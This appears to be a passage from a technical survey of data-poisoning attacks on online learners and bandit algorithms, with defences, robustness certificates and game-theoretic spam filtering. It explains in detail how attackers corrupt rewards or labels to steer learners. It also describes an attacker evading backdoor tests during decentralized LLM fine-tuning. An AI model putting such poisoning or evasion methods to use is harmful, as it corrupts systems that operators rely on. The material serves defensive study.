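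The teacher describes an input as x, and the learner converts it to G(x), where G is an unknown linear function. Suppose G(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and the learner's weights are (1, 2). The learner's score for x is then

(x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂.

The teacher tests (1, 0) and gets a score of 3, then tests (0, 1) and gets −1. These scores give it the weights (3, −1) in its own features, which it can use to predict the score of any input without knowing G or w. Liu and colleagues call this reconstruction a virtual learner. With d features, the teacher needs d queries, and the calculation is the same as the one used to extract a logistic regression model.

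The teacher then works out how each available example would change the virtual learner v and picks the one that brings it closest to the target v*. If an update moves v by −η∇ℓ, the squared distance to the target changes by

η²‖∇ℓ‖² − 2η (v − v*)·∇ℓ

and the teacher looks for the example that makes this as negative as possible. If G preserves lengths and angles, one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can apply every later update to the virtual learner itself. Otherwise it has to repeat the exam after each update, though it can reuse the same d queries.

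Under suitable conditions, the number of training examples the teacher needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted distance from the target. Each thousandfold reduction in ε adds the same number of examples.

If the teacher sees only the learner's labels, the number of exam queries grows with d² instead of d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The teacher must also know the overall size of the learner's weights, which the labels don't reveal. This size matters because the same update turns a classifier with small weights further than one with large weights.

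In a test on handwritten sevens and nines, the teacher and the learner each used their own 24 random combinations of the pixel values, and the learner returned only labels. At first the teacher did about as well as one with full knowledge of the learner, but it later fell behind because of errors in its estimate. The comparison does not count the exam queries, so it shows that good estimates save training examples but not that they save interactions overall. According to *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022), later work has also covered learners that can only approximate the target.

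### What a hostile teacher could use

The quizzes work just as well for an attacker, because anyone who can query a learner can compare its answers with those of a target model, whether that target is correct or harmful. An attacker can also choose examples on which the learner and the target disagree. Suya and colleagues' poisoning attacker does something similar with a model it trains itself. Liu and colleagues' calculation works for any target the learner can represent.

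The guarantees are harder to transfer because in both papers the teacher supplies all the training data. If an attacker's target contradicts an honest example, the quiz algorithm's bound no longer applies. The bound could still hold for a target that fits all the honest data and is wrong only on inputs those data don't cover. Even then, the attacker has to control the labels of its own examples, and the operator has to retrain the learner after every round.

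Honest data also move an online learner between the attacker's examples, so a virtual learner soon becomes outdated. Liu and colleagues consider two harmless versions of this problem, a learner that forgets part of each lesson and a learner with several teachers. In both cases, the teacher has to keep testing the learner to know its current state.

### Attacking a learner through its rewards

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chose. The program must divide its choices between testing arms it has seldom tried and using the arm that has given the best rewards so far. On a news site, for example, the arms can be articles, and the reward is a click.

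The standard measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the average reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. A good algorithm's regret over T rounds grows with log T, so it chooses each inferior arm only about log T times.

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker that intercepts a learner's rewards. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the resulting reward, and may report a different reward to the learner. The attacker tries to make the learner choose an inferior target arm almost every time, while keeping the total size of its changes small.

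The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone and lowers the rewards of the other arms until the target looks best. As in any bandit problem, the learner then settles on the arm that looks best and rarely tries the others. The attacker has to change rewards only in those rare rounds, so the total change it makes grows with log T. Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the attacker would have to change the reward each time the learner chose the target, which is almost every round.

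The ε-greedy algorithm usually chooses the arm with the highest average reward but sometimes picks one at random. If there are two arms and the probability of a random choice in round t is 1/t, the learner tries the worse-looking arm about five times in 10,000 rounds and about ten times in 100 million.

The attacker doesn't know the true average rewards, so it estimates them from what it has seen. It keeps the reported average of every other arm below the target's by a margin of 2β(N), where N is the number of times the learner has chosen the target and

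β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · ln(π²KN²/3δ) ).

K is the number of arms, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and δ is a small probability that the estimates are wrong. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is 0.33 after one observation and 0.02 after a thousand.

Suppose the target's average is 0 and the current margin is 0.1. Another arm has a reported average of −0.1 after four tries, and its fifth try gives a reward of 1. Reporting this reward truthfully would raise the arm's average to 0.12, above the target's. The attacker instead reports −0.1, which is 1.1 less than the true reward and keeps the average at −0.1.

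In a simulation with these noise settings, the attacked ε-greedy learner chose the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. Without an attack, it chose that arm six times.

Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB (upper confidence bound), a popular algorithm that chooses the arm with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms with few observations, and it grows slowly while an arm goes unused. The attacker can push an arm's average down by an extra amount Δ₀, so the bonus takes longer to make up the difference. With σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, the theorem limits the learner to about 147 choices of each non-target arm if Δ₀ is 0.1, and to about eight if it is 0.5. In a simulation over ten million rounds, UCB chose the target in all but two. As with the planned attacks on other online learners,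 most of the cost came at the beginning.

If the attacker knows T in advance, it can choose Δ₀ so that the total reward corruption needed against UCB grows only as √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also describes an attack with this growth rate and proves the first lower bound on the total corruption an attacker needs.

These results assume that the attacker can lower a reward by any amount, which is impossible if the reward is a click or no click. They also assume that the attacker has access to the channel that carries the rewards, which an ordinary visitor to a website does not. Jun and colleagues consider such access realistic for large services, where separate systems choose the actions, collect the rewards and update the learner.

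Other attackers interfere at different points. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that sees information about the user before it chooses an arm. The attacker alters stored rewards before the next update so that the learner will choose a particular arm for a particular kind of user. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), the attacker changes the learner's action instead of its reward. To attack UCB this way, the attacker doesn't need to know the average rewards, and the total amount of manipulation also grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

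### Attacking without knowing the algorithm

Jun and colleagues designed a separate attack for each algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, found one that needs no information about the algorithm. Whenever the learner chooses an arm a other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by

m(a) − m(target) + β(N(a)) + β(N(target)),

or leaves it alone if this is negative. Here m is the average of an arm's original rewards, and N is the number of times the learner has chosen it. The two β terms allow for errors in the averages, so the reduction is very likely at least as large as the true gap between the arms. The attacker can calculate all of this just by watching which arms the learner chooses and what they pay.

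The theorem assumes that the learner's regret grows with log T. The attack then succeeds with high probability, and the total manipulation it needs also grows with log T. This is possible because a learner that quickly abandons bad arms also quickly abandons good arms that the attacker has made look bad. A learner that used a fixed share of its rounds on every arm would force the attacker to keep manipulating it, but it would waste rounds on bad arms when nobody was attacking.

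An attacker who does not know the learner's algorithm has to change the rewards more. In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, the general attack's total change to the rewards was slightly larger than that of Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy and much larger than that of their attack on UCB.

Liu and Shroff also studied attackers who know the algorithm and can edit a stored batch of rewards before the learner updates. In 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards, every attack gave the learner at least a 95% probability of choosing the worst arm next. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for ε-greedy, less than 2% for UCB, and less than 5% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each arm at random and picks the highest.

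### Robust bandit algorithms

Bandit algorithms are vulnerable partly because early observations have lasting effects. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all arms in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can make it drop the best arm by corrupting the first observations, on the order of log T of them, and the learner then collects no further data on that arm that could correct the mistake.

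Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, run several copies of this algorithm, some much less often than others. A copy that runs in 1% of rounds, chosen at random, receives on average 1% of the corruption. It learns more slowly but more reliably, and when it drops an arm, the faster copies must drop it too. The combined algorithm does not require the amount of corruption as an input. Its regret grows in proportion to the total corruption C, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker prepares for any arm.

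*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm that reduces the damage and never drops an arm for good. It works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the last. In each period, it tries the arms that did badly in the previous one less often, and it ignores all older data. A corrupted observation therefore can't mislead it permanently.

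With ten arms, nine of which pay 0.1 less than the best, and C = 100, the main term of the earlier bound is 90,000, while BARBAR's two main terms add up to 1,090. These figures omit constants and logarithms, which are large. For a million rounds and a 5% risk of failure, for example, BARBAR tries each arm about 10,600 times before it first compares them.

*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) gives a regret bound of R + O(√(CR)), where R is the bound without corruption. Such bounds are hard to compare directly because some papers calculate regret from the altered rewards and others from the true averages. Liu and Lai propose a defence against altered actions, with regret at most on the order of max(log T, A). A is an upper bound on the attacker's total cost, and the defender must know it in advance.

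These defences are compatible with Liu and Shroff's result that no efficient bandit algorithm is safe, because the two assume different attackers. Liu and Shroff explain that their attacker acts after seeing the learner's choice, while Lykouris and colleagues' attacker has to prepare changes for all the arms beforehand. The two models also count these changes differently. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a gap of 0.5 between two arms for 100,000 rounds. Liu and Shroff's model counts changes only in the few rounds in which the learner tries the better arm. In the other model, the attacker must have a change of at least 0.5 ready in every round, and all of these count, so C is at least 50,000. The learner can't lose more than 50,000 in total, so a limit proportional to C guarantees nothing.

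The robust algorithms are therefore useful against an attacker who controls a limited number of rounds. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of bots that trigger a competitor's advertisement and don't click on it, to make it look unpopular. If the bots account for 1,000 of a million page views and a click counts as 1, C is at most 1,000. An attacker who can intercept every reward has no such limit.

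## What limits how far an online learner can be pushed?

A learner that tracks an average provides a simple example of how far an attacker with a limited share of the data can push the estimate. Suppose honest examples average 0 and the attacker sets a share p of all examples to the value A. The estimate settles around pA, which is 0.5 when p = 10% and A = 5. If the operator clips every input to the range from −2 to 2, the attacker's 5s count as 2s, and the estimate settles around 0.2.

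The operator can therefore reduce either the attacker's share of the data or the influence of a single example. But clipping also limits how far the learner can follow honest data. If the honest average rises to 3, a learner that clips at 2 never gets past 2. The step size, which isn't in the formula, affects how quickly the learner moves. A learner that moves a tenth of the way to each new example gets halfway to 0.5 after about seven examples, and one that moves a hundredth of the way needs about 69, but both settle around the same value.

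### The teacher-student model

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti's *Attacks on online learners* (2023) calculates a similar limit for learners that predict labels. In this model, the "teacher" is the honest source of data, whereas in machine teaching the word means the person who designs the data. The student is the online learner. The attacker intercepts each batch, chooses a number a, and replaces every label with

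(1 − a) · (teacher's label) + a · (target model's label).

With a = 0 the labels stay as they are, with a = 1 they match the target model, and with a larger a they overshoot it. The attacker wants to minimise

½Ca² + ½(distance between student and target)²

where the distance between teacher and target counts as 1. C is the price of changing labels, and 1/C is the attack strength.

If the attacker uses the same a in every batch, a linear student with very large batches ends up a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. The remaining distance is 1 − a, so the attacker minimises ½Ca² + ½(1 − a)². The best choice is a = 1/(C + 1), and the student settles at

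d = 1/(C + 1)

of the way to the target. Margiotta and colleagues get the same answer from the full control problem. The formula also explains why the best plan in the earlier averaging example settled at 0.91, since C was 0.1 there.

The student's weights change smoothly with the attack strength, but its accuracy changes abruptly. If the attacker wants to reverse every label, the target's weights are the teacher's multiplied by −1, and the student's are the teacher's multiplied by 1 − 2d. This factor is about 0.05 at C = 1.1, where the student still classifies everything correctly, and about −0.05 at C = 0.9, where it gets every label wrong. The critical attack strength is therefore 1. (The paper's formula for the accuracy is printed the wrong way round, but its text gives the same threshold.) At C = 1.1, an operator who monitored only accuracy would notice nothing, even though the student's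 scores had shrunk to about a twentieth of their original size.

Small batches help the attacker. For a greedy attacker and inputs that follow a bell curve, the average student settles at

d = 1 / ( C · P/(P + 2) + 1 )

where P is the number of examples in a batch.

| Price C | Attack strength | d, one example per batch | d, ten per batch | d, very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
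| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

With one example at a time, the attacker can make its largest changes to the examples that move the student most. With a large batch, it has to apply one value of a to every example. At C = 1, the attacker gets further with single examples than with very large batches, even though a averages only 0.25 with single examples and 0.5 with large batches. Large batches are safer only if the attacker can't set each label separately. If it can, d is 1/(C/3 + 1) for every batch size, including one. Small batches also make the student fluctuate, so its average accuracy falls gradually around the critical strength instead of dropping at once.

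The greedy attacker in the averaging example stalled at 0.50 because it ignored the lasting effect of each change. Margiotta and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the benefit of the next update by the number of updates its effect lasts, about 50 for their linear student. Multiplying by ten would make the attacker in the averaging example also settle at 0.91. On simple simulated learners, these attacks did only slightly worse than those of an attacker who knew the whole stream, so a defender can't count on the attacker being unable to plan ahead.

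Clean data weaken the attack. If the attacker can change only a share ρ of each large batch, d is about 1/(C/ρ + 1), so with a share of 10% the critical strength rises from 1 to 10. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't compensate for the clean labels. An attacker who does can overshoot the target labels, unless the operator clips them. If a can't exceed 1 and the attacker changes a random tenth of the labels by the same proportion, the student moves at most a tenth of the way, which is the limit pA again.

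Margiotta and colleagues tested greedy attacks on real images. A logistic regression model and LeNet, a small neural network, learned to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, were pretrained on ImageNet and updated only their last layer to distinguish cats from dogs. The results are averages over ten streams of 100,000 batches, except for LeNet, which had single runs. Every model's accuracy collapsed when the attack exceeded a critical strength, and smaller batches made the attack more effective. For logistic regression, the critical strength was about 1, as the formula predicts. The larger networks also used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero at each update. This kept them from reaching the target even under strong attacks, but also from matching the teacher when there was almost no attack. None of the learners tried to detect the attack.

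### Filtering by distance from trusted data

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, tested filters that discard suspicious examples before a linear classifier learns from them. The simplest is a norm filter, which accepts any example whose feature vector has a length of at most R. Two others use a trusted set of clean examples to calculate the centre of each class. The centroid filter accepts an example if it is close enough to the centre of its labelled class. The slab filter measures this distance only along the line connecting the two centres, so it ignores unusual values in other directions. Steinhardt and colleagues had studied the centroid and slab filters in 2017, in their work on certified defences for batch learners.

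Suppose a spam filter uses one feature, with values around 2 for spam and around −2 for legitimate mail, so the correct weight is positive. If the filter accepts only training examples within 1 of the centre for their label, accepted spam is always positive and accepted legitimate mail always negative. Every accepted example then raises the weight, so no amount of poison can make it negative. If the filter accepts examples within 2.5 of the centre, the attacker can send examples with a value of −0.5 labelled as spam, and each one lowers the weight.

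Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of features. If the accepted examples include arbitrarily small ones that push the model toward the target, a simple attack succeeds, and the number of poisoned examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If no combination of accepted examples can push the model toward the target, no attack reaches it. The norm filter always allows the simple attack, because it limits the length of each step but not the direction. Halving a small R roughly doubles the number of examples this attack needs, but a small R also excludes honest data.

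Having people label the attacker's examples can help too. If all the labels are correct, an attacker can't reverse a linear classifier whose threshold is zero, because every correctly labelled example points at least slightly in the right direction. But the attacker can still choose examples that barely point that way, and these can turn the classifier by almost 90 degrees if honest data don't counteract them.

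Wang and colleagues tested the three distance filters on tumour data, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of fashion items. The attacker knew the filter and its threshold but couldn't alter the trusted data. The slab filter was the strongest overall, and the norm filter was the weakest. The slab filter could stop attempts to reverse the final model while still accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples.

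When the attacker supplied 10% of the stream and errors were counted for every intermediate model, the lowest error rates mostly came from filters set to keep 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let in too many poisoned examples. The difficulty of the task also mattered. Clean examples quickly undid the damage on the tumour data, which have only nine features, but on the film reviews, which have 100, weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than the number of examples it had sent.

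Two constructed cases illustrate the difference. In both, the learner uses the norm filter, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first case, the inputs are only 1 and −1, so each clean example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The second case has 10,000 features. Each clean example involves only one of them, but a poisoned example can shift all 10,000 weights a little at once. With probability above 99%, the attacker can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

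A filter with fixed centres can also reject honest data that has changed. If the honest average moves from 0 to 3 and the filter accepts only values within 2 of the old centre, it rejects typical honest examples and continues to accept the attacker's. The operator can let the centre follow the accepted data, but the attacker can then move it by always sending values at the edge of the accepted range. If honest examples stay at 0, a share p of the data is poison and the filter accepts values within 2 of its centre, the centre settles around 2p/(1 − p), or 0.22 for a share of 10%. An attacker who supplies more than half of the data can move the centre without limit. Wang and colleagues also cite 2018 work in which Koh and colleagues broke several filters of this kind in batch learning.

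### Robust averages and slower updates

A learner can also limit the influence of extreme examples without rejecting any. For instance, it can track the median by moving its estimate a fixed step toward each new example. Suppose honest data follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of examples are poisoned. With small steps, the estimate settles around 0.14, even if the attacker's values are in the millions. But an attacker who controls more than half of the stream can move the estimate anywhere. The protection also weakens with many features, because the attacker can shift every median at once. With 100 features, shifts of 0.14 in each add up to a straight-line distance of 1.4.

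The drawback of a median tracker is slower adaptation. If the average of the honest examples jumps from 0 to 10, a median tracker with steps of 0.1 needs about 90 examples to cover 90% of the distance, while a learner that moves a tenth of the way to each new example needs 22.

Bagging uses the same idea on whole models. The operator trains many classifiers, each on a small random sample of the data, and takes a majority vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that this limits the damage in batch training. If 10 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each classifier trains on 100 random examples, about 90% of the classifiers train only on clean data, so the attacker can't overturn a clear majority. If the attacker supplies 10% of a stream, almost every sample of 100 contains poisoned examples, so the vote no longer provides any guarantee.

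Smaller steps protect against short attacks. If an attacker controls 20 consecutive examples and sets them all to 5, the averaging learner moves from 0 to 4.4 with a step size of 0.1, but only to 0.9 with a step size of 0.01. The slower learner also needs about 230 examples to make 90% of an adjustment to honest data, including when it recovers from an attack. A persistent attacker can still move it just as far by controlling more examples. Wang and Chaudhuri found that steps that start large and shrink quickly are worse.

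### Testing and undoing updates

An operator can hold back each update until the new model passes a test on trusted examples. This stops sudden damage, such as the damage caused by the last batch of an accumulative attack. But if the test allows accuracy to drop by half a percentage point per update, accuracy can fall by ten points over 20 updates. Comparing each new model with a fixed standard prevents this, but when honest data change, the trusted examples become outdated and good updates start to fail. An attacker can also target inputs that the test doesn't cover.

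Even a broad test of accuracy may not show how far an attack has moved a model's weights. Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 batches, or tasks, in a stream of CIFAR-100 pictures used to train a pretrained network that updated only its last layer. Test accuracy remained "deceptively stable". As in the teacher-student model, the weights had moved without changing many predicted labels.

More specific tests can work better. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a group of computers that train a language model together and test one another's updates for backdoors. In one experiment, the attacker knew the test inputs and trained its update to answer them normally. The other computers still ejected it in the fifth round, the same round in which they ejected an attacker without this knowledge. The extra training helped the attacker later, but a second test still caught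 its update. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence that such tests withstand informed attackers in general.

After poison gets through, the operator can return to an earlier model if it knows which one is clean. A large change in the model can come from a poisoned task or from an honest task that corrects earlier poison. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates into a score that cancels the effect of everything before them. For the averaging learner, the score is |a(t) − a(t−1)|, the difference between the two newest examples. If the score is unusually high compared with recent ones, the learner discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which one was poisoned.

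In Hu and Duan's tests, this method detected all the poisoned tasks, both for the pretrained network and for a small one that learned CIFAR-10 from scratch. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was close to that of an unattacked learner. The exact version of the method stores around 300 million numbers for a model with 10,000 weights, but an approximation reduces this to a small multiple of the number of weights.

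The score also shows how to get around the defence. An attacker who shifts the data a little further with each task never causes a large difference between neighbours, and a lasting shift raises an alarm only when it begins. An honest change of the same size raises the same alarm. For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most on the order of

K² / (εT)

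after T tasks, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and ε is the accepted risk of a false alarm. Undetected poison therefore fades if K stays fixed while T grows. If the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks, K²/T grows with T and the guarantee is lost. The proof also assumes that the correct model never changes, so it says nothing about how well the learner adapts.

Rollback is useless against an attacker who poisons nearly every task, because the learner would discard everything. If the attacker's noise is limited and averages to zero, Hu and Duan propose adjusting the penalty for moving away from the old model separately for each direction in which the data vary. This is meant to keep the attacker from concentrating its noise where the model is most sensitive. They prove that, in a special case, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

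### What can be guaranteed?

A learner that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one. A certificate is a proven upper bound on the damage that any attack within stated limits can do. Bose and colleagues calculate certificates against their dynamic attacker, who can fill a fixed share of the stream with permitted examples.

They assign every possible model θ a value λ(θ), which stands for the future harm the attacker can expect after pushing the learner there. Suppose that for every model and every permitted example,

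(harm now) + (expected change in λ) ≤ c.

Over a long stream, the changes in λ add up to the difference between its last and first values, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps. The average harm therefore can't exceed c. This is true for any λ, so the defender can look for the one that gives the lowest c.

In one example, the averaging learner has a step size of 0.1, honest examples are at 0, 10% of examples are poison, and inputs are clipped at 2. Harm is the squared error θ². With λ(θ) = 8.14θ², which is about the best multiple of θ², the upper bound c is 0.072. An attacker who always sends 2 causes an average squared error of 0.059. The worst possible attack therefore causes an average squared error between 0.059 and 0.072, even if nobody knows what that attack is.

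For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues' certificate is an upper limit on the average hinge loss, which is zero for confidently correct answers and at least 1 for every wrong one. A certificate of 0.3 therefore means that at most 30% of answers are wrong on average. A certificate above 1 guarantees little, since a model with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1. The defence is to choose the step size and the strength of the pull toward zero. They chose these settings on some pairs of digits and tested them on another pair, and did the same with pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 collection. With 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the three attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate allowed. They obtained similar certificates for a linear model that scores the helpfulness and correctness of chatbot answers, and found that badly chosen settings left this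 learner much more vulnerable.

The defence for estimating an average with 20 features is random noise, and the reported error is much lower than without it. This is surprising because the noise averages to zero and the update is linear. An attacker who ignored the noise would therefore shift the estimate just as far, and the noise itself would add to the squared error. The improvement may depend on how the simulated attacker responded to the noise.

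These certificates apply to the long-run average, so the damage can be worse for a short time. They also assume a fixed source of honest data and have to be recalculated when that source changes. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

They describe their framework as the first to give certificates against attackers who adapt during learning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) had already covered adaptive changes to a bounded number of training examples, for any model trained by gradient descent or similar methods. Its method calculates a region that must contain every model the attacker could produce. In the averaging case, if inputs are clipped at 2 and an attacker can change one of ten examples, this region extends 0.2 to either side of the clean estimate. The 2024 guarantee applies when there is a limit on the number of poisoned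 examples in a training run, while theirs applies when there is a limit on the poisoned share of an endless stream.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) develops the same approach for attackers who can change examples either slightly or arbitrarily, and tracks the effect through several rounds of training. The attacker knows the data, the starting weights and all the settings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for the exact worst case instead of an upper bound on it. Mixed-integer programs are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They are NP-hard in general, so exact certificates are likely to remain limited to small models and short training runs.

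## What does game theory add to the attacker's optimisation problem?

Most of the attacks described so far are optimal against a classifier or learning rule that does not change in response. A defender who expects such an attack can prepare for it, and an attacker who expects the preparation can choose a different attack. Bose and colleagues' certificates partly account for this, because the defender chooses the learner's settings to guard against the worst possible attack. Game theory covers the general case, in which each side anticipates the other's reasoning. Its solutions often include deliberately random choices, which give no advantage against an opponent who never reacts.

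### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose an operator has two detectors but has time to run only one on each input. The attacker has two attacks. The table gives the probability that each detector catches each attack.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Detector 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the operator always runs detector 1, the attacker will use attack 2 as soon as they notice, and the operator will catch it 30% of the time. If the operator always runs detector 2, the attacker will use attack 1, and the operator will catch it 40% of the time. A fixed choice of detector therefore guarantees a catch rate of at most 40%.

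The operator can do better by running detector 1 on a random 40% of inputs and detector 2 on the rest. The chance of catching attack 1 is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the chance of catching attack 2 is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6. Knowing these percentages doesn't help the attacker, who would have to predict which detector will check a particular input.

No other mix guarantees more, because an attacker who tosses a coin between the two attacks limits either detector to 0.6. The two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), a linear program can find the best mixes even for a much larger table, as *equilibria in adversarial supervised learning* notes.

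The 0.6 chance of detection applies to a single attempt. If the operator draws a new detector for every input and the attacker needs only one success, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, in three attempts and above 0.99 in ten. Drawing one detector per sender and keeping it doesn't help. An attacker who sends attack 1, then attack 2, then attack 1 again gets through with probability 0.83, because one of the two attacks is bound to be well suited to evading that detector. The operator therefore needs to limit attempts as well as randomise, for example by blocking the sender after the first detection, which limits the attacker to a 40% chance per account.

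### A spam filter that expects disguises

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave a spam filter a model of the spammer. They start with an ordinary naive Bayes filter trained on untouched mail. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past this filter, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. The new filter then allows for those changes. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

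P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum runs over every x that the spammer would send as x′. The corresponding probability for legitimate mail stays the same, because only spammers disguise their messages.

An invented filter that checks for the words "buy" and "meeting" illustrates the effect. Half of all mail is spam. Of the spam, 80% contains "buy" alone and 2% contains both words. Of the legitimate mail, 2% contains "buy" alone and 1% contains both. As in one of Dalvi and colleagues' settings, a correct decision earns 1 point, missing spam loses 1, and blocking a legitimate message loses 10. The filter should therefore flag a message if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. It flags messages with "buy" alone, which are 40 times as likely to be spam, and passes messages with both words, which are twice as likely.

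The spammer responds by adding "meeting" to every message that has only "buy". Messages with both words now make up 82% of spam, so their ratio rises to 82 and the new filter flags them. It passes messages with "buy" alone, since spammers no longer send any. The share of legitimate mail it blocks falls from 2% to 1%, so the disguise has made filtering slightly easier.

Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar effect on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the new one missed 93. The new filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

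These results depend on the defender knowing the spammer's exact costs and goals when building the new filter, and on the spammer planning against the old filter without suspecting that it has been replaced. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player adapts only once.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue, with both sides updating in every round. The new filter beat an ordinary one each time, but the players never reached stable strategies, and the filter's results alternated between two values. Once spammers add certain innocent words, those words stop being evidence of legitimate mail. Spammers then switch to other words, and the first set soon looks innocent again.

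The two detectors show how much this cycle can hurt the operator. Suppose the operator always switches to the detector that would have been best against the last attack, and the attacker sees the switch before sending the next one. The operator switches to detector 1 and faces attack 2, then switches to detector 2 and faces attack 1, and so on. The catch rate alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, averaging 0.35, which is lower than the 0.4 the operator would get by running detector 2 forever. Frequent retraining is a good defence only if the attacker reacts more slowly than the operator.

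### When the learner moves first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a Stackelberg game in which the learner moves first. The game is written as a bilevel problem, like Mei and Zhu's poisoning attack but with the roles reversed. The learner chooses the weights w, subject to the constraint that the senders make their best reply.

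In the simplest version, senders want their messages to have low spam scores but pay for changing them. They minimise

(1/n) Σ [ w·x̂ᵢ + (ρ/2)‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖² ]

where xᵢ is the original message, x̂ᵢ is the altered one, and ρ is the price of changes. The best reply is x̂ᵢ = xᵢ − w/ρ, which lowers every score by ‖w‖²/ρ. With w = (2, 1) and ρ = 5, senders change the two features by −0.4 and −0.2, and the score falls by 1.

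The learner can account for this reply when it trains. Doubling all the weights doubles the difference in score between spam and legitimate mail, but it quadruples the drop that senders can achieve, so large weights are risky. The solution is equivalent to a support vector machine with uneven margins. An ordinary support vector machine tries to give all spam in the training data a score of at least 1 and all legitimate mail a score of at most −1. If the learner expects scores to fall by 1, it aims for at least 2 for spam and at most 0 for legitimate mail on the original messages.

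For more general costs, Brückner and Scheffer replace the senders' problem with an equation, much as Mei and Zhu do for the learner's training. This works if the senders' loss is smooth and convex and they can change the features without restriction. The resulting problem is usually not convex, so the learner may find only a local optimum.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail and tested it on later mail in 20 consecutive periods. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression in 57 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in five. It also beat, by 48 to 9, a Stackelberg filter that assumed the senders only wanted to harm the learner. That assumption fits senders poorly, because they just want their mail to arrive.

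The advantage was small on a collection that covered only about three months, and it shrank as the training set grew. The spammers in these collections had also written their messages years earlier with other filters in mind, so they were not reacting to the filters in the test. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method copes with changes in spam over time, but only indirect evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who probes this particular filter.

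### When both sides move at once

Email providers don't publish their filters, so a model in which the attacker sees everything is usually too pessimistic. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) study a game in which the learner and the senders move at the same time, each knowing the other's objective but not its move.

They prove that this game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, if three conditions hold. Both sides' losses must be smooth and convex, both must face a penalty that rises more and more steeply as their choices become more extreme, and the sets of possible weights and messages must be closed, bounded and convex. The two-detector game has no such equilibrium because the learner can't choose anything between detector 1 and detector 2. In this game the weights can take intermediate values,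 so the learner can compromise by choosing a single classifier.

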